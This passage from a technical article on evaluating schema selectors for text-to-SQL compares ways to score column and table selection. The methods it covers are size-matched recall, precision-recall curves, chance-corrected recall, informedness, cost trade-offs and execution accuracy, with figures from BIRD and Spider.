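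Precision and recall don't fully explain the differences in accuracy in the table. RESDSQL and CHS-SQL with value matching have almost identical column scores, but their accuracy differs by 3.1 points, or about 32 questions. One possible reason is that RESDSQL passed along more irrelevant tables.

### Comparing selections of the same size

Another way to correct recall is to compare selectors only when they return the same number of items. If two selections for a question are the same size, the one with more hits has both higher recall and higher precision. A selector then gains nothing by returning everything, because any selector it is compared with must also return everything.

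Picariello and colleagues tested whether following foreign keys finds tables that similarity search misses. Following the keys returns more tables, which could raise recall by itself, so they let plain similarity search return just as many tables for each question. At their default setting, following the keys still added 8 points of recall on single BIRD databases, 2 points on the merged BIRD pool and 3 points on the merged Spider pool.

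They also measured recall separately for bridge tables, which a query uses only to join other tables. For the smallest selections, following foreign keys raised recall of these tables by 15 points on BIRD and by 6 or 7 points on Spider. The gain shrank as the selections grew, because similarity search eventually returned the bridge tables as well.

*AutoLink* compared its system with two similarity methods on BIRD, matching only the average number of columns returned, about 36 for each. The stronger similarity method, a model that reads the question and a column together, had 72.4% strict recall, compared with 97.4% for AutoLink.

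Even these matched averages include pass-through questions. The two similarity methods were limited to 40 columns, so an average of about 36 means that some databases had fewer than 40 and the methods returned them all. Their strict recall on the remaining questions must have been lower than the published figures. Matching the size for each question, or reporting pass-through questions separately, would avoid this problem.

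Matching the number of columns returned is harder when a selector can't control that number. On Spider 2.0-Lite, AutoLink's strict recall was 27.2 points higher than that of SQL-to-Schema, the runner-up, but it returned 159.4 columns on average, compared with 49.0 for SQL-to-Schema. Running SQL-to-Schema five times instead of once and merging the results added only 16 columns and used five times as many tokens. The stronger similarity method is the better comparison because it returned 153.8 columns, close to AutoLink's average. Its strict recall was 57.6%, compared with 91.2% for AutoLink.

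A comparison at one size doesn't say which size to use. It can also change with the size, as it did for bridge tables.

### Precision-recall curves

If a selector gives every column a score, an evaluator can try every threshold and plot precision against recall. Returning the full schema is the last point on this curve, with 100% recall and precision equal to π. The area under the curve summarises all the thresholds. A selector that gives every column the same score gets an area of about π, or 6% for BIRD columns.

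This is a stricter test than the usual AUC, which the many obviously irrelevant columns inflate. Glass and colleagues report both for BIRD columns:

| Selector | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Generative | 94.15% | 69.18% |
| Extractive | 99.35% | 93.77% |

AUC makes the two selectors look similar, and the precision-recall curve separates them by almost 25 points.

The area under the curve has its own bias, because it gives equal weight to every level of recall. A selector can get much of its area at 30% or 50% recall, where almost no query would have all its columns. The curve also requires a detailed score for each column. Glass and colleagues scored columns for the generative selector by counting how often they appeared in repeated samples, which they call a crude estimate of confidence. The generative selector's low area may partly reflect these crude scores.

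### Correcting for chance

An evaluator can also rescale a score so that a trivial strategy gets zero and a perfect system gets 100%:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The formula fails for recall if the trivial strategy is returning everything, because the floor is then 100% and the formula divides by zero. The floor has to be the expected recall of a random selection of the same size instead, which is *r*/*N* when the selector returns *r* of *N* items.

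Rescaling removes the effect of pass-through questions from an average. The selector and random selection both score 100% on those questions, so the questions add nothing to the numerator or the denominator. The embedding linker that Beskorovainyi tested had 96.53% recall overall and random selection had about 82%, so the linker's rescaled score is about 80%. Using only the questions where the linker dropped tables gives nearly the same result, about 81%.

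But rescaled recall still has a version of the original fault. Any selection with full recall scores 100%, however large, unless it includes the entire schema. In the library example, returning 39 of the 40 columns earns 100% as long as the dropped column isn't gold.

Subtracting the floor without dividing can rank selectors differently from rescaling. In the library's five-question test, the pruning selector scored higher under subtraction, by 75 points to 50. The fallback selector led under rescaling, by 91% to 88%, because rescaling measures only the share of the room above chance that a selector used.

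Another correction rescales recall by the highest score a selector could reach. Kosiuk and colleagues report capped table recall, which divides the hits by *k* when the selector may return only *k* tables and the query needs more. A selector limited to five tables can then score 100% on a query that needs eight. This is fairer to small selections, but a selector that returns the full schema still scores 100%.

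Informedness, also known as Youden's index, subtracts the usual false positive rate from recall:

informedness = h / g − (r − h) / (N − g)

Informedness is zero for both the full schema (100% − 100%) and an empty selection (0% − 0%). A random selection of any size is also expected to score zero, because it should include the same share of relevant and irrelevant items. A selector that returns almost everything scores low too, with 39 of the library's columns earning only 3%.

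The weakness of informedness is that its weights depend on the size of the schema. Missing one gold column lowers the score by 1/*g*, while including an extra column lowers it by 1/(*N* − *g*). One missing column is therefore as bad as 9 extra ones for the question about open loans, 15 at BIRD's average sizes, and 161 for a question with five gold columns on the largest database, which has 812 columns. On that database, a selector could add a hundred useless columns and lose only about 12 points.

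These weights can change which system scores higher. By the averages Cao and colleagues report, RSL-SQL has an informedness of about 86%, while the half of it that uses only the draft query has about 87%. The complete system finds more gold columns, but it adds about 26 unneeded columns for each extra gold one, and informedness falls when that number exceeds 15.

### Putting a price on each error

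Every measure that combines the two kinds of error has some exchange rate between them, so an evaluator may as well choose the rate openly. Suppose a complete selection is worth *V*, an incomplete one is worth nothing, and each column passed to the model costs *c*. The average value of a selector is:

value = V × strict recall − c × columns returned

On BIRD, RSL-SQL with GPT-4o returned 63.26 fewer columns than the full schema, and its strict recall was 5.68 points lower. The full schema is therefore the better choice when 0.0568 × *V* is greater than 63.26 × *c*, or when *V*/*c* exceeds about 1,114.

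The same calculation for the two halves of RSL-SQL gives a best choice for every exchange rate:

| V/c | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 11 | Pass nothing and don't attempt the question |
| 11 to 20 | Columns picked from the question only |
| 20 to 71 | Columns named in the draft query only |
| 71 to 1,114 | The complete RSL-SQL selection |
| Above 1,114 | The full schema |

Suppose that describing a column takes 50 tokens and that a million tokens cost $2. Each column then costs $0.0001, so the full schema is the best choice if a complete selection is worth more than about 11 cents. It would easily be worth more than that to a company whose analysts would otherwise spend several minutes on each question.

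Tokens aren't the only cost, because *c* should also include any accuracy lost to distracting columns.

The formula makes several simplifications:

- It gives an incomplete selection no value, although some queries succeed without a gold column.
- It charges the same for every column, although a column that closely resembles a needed one is probably more harmful than an obviously irrelevant one.
- It leaves out the cost of selecting. RSL-SQL prompts a model with the full schema twice before it has a selection, so the shorter schema saves tokens only in later steps.

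A developer can correct for these effects after measuring them. The threshold of 1,114 also applies only to this selector on databases like BIRD's.

### Measuring the final answers

An evaluator can avoid choosing weights by measuring execution accuracy with and without the selector. This measure reflects what users care about, and it includes lucky guesses, alternative queries and the harm from distracting columns. An empty selection should score close to zero, because the model would have to guess every table name. Returning the full schema earns credit only for questions the model then answers correctly.

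Cao and colleagues describe the effect of a selector as *y* − *x*, where *y* is the number of wrong answers that the shorter schema corrects and *x* is the number of right answers it spoils. Reporting both numbers is more useful than reporting only the difference, because a selector that corrects 60 answers and spoils 55 has almost no net effect, but a system that could choose well between the two schemas would benefit from it. RSL-SQL tries to do this by writing one query from each schema and asking a model to choose between the two queries.

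Execution accuracy takes more resources to measure than recall and changes with the model that writes the SQL. It often can't separate good selectors, as when six systems in the EviLink comparison finished within about two points. It also doesn't measure the tokens or time a system uses, so evaluators have to report those alongside it.

Its main limitation is that a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. The selector may have dropped a column, or the model may have written a bad query from a complete selection. Running the same model with an ideal selection helps separate these causes. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Safdarian and colleagues found 64.41% accuracy with ideal selection and 62.91% with their best selector, so better table selection could add only about 1.5 points.

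The answer depends on what counts as ideal. With a different model, Glass and colleagues measured 64.67% on BIRD when they supplied the gold tables, 73.40% with only the gold columns, and 77.64% when they also said what each column was for, such as filtering or sorting. Part of that rise comes from removing distractions and part from hints about the reference query that no selector would have. So if the model fails a question but answers it correctly when given the gold columns, the selector is probably, but not certainly, the cause. If the model still fails, the fault probably lies in the SQL writing or in the reference answer.
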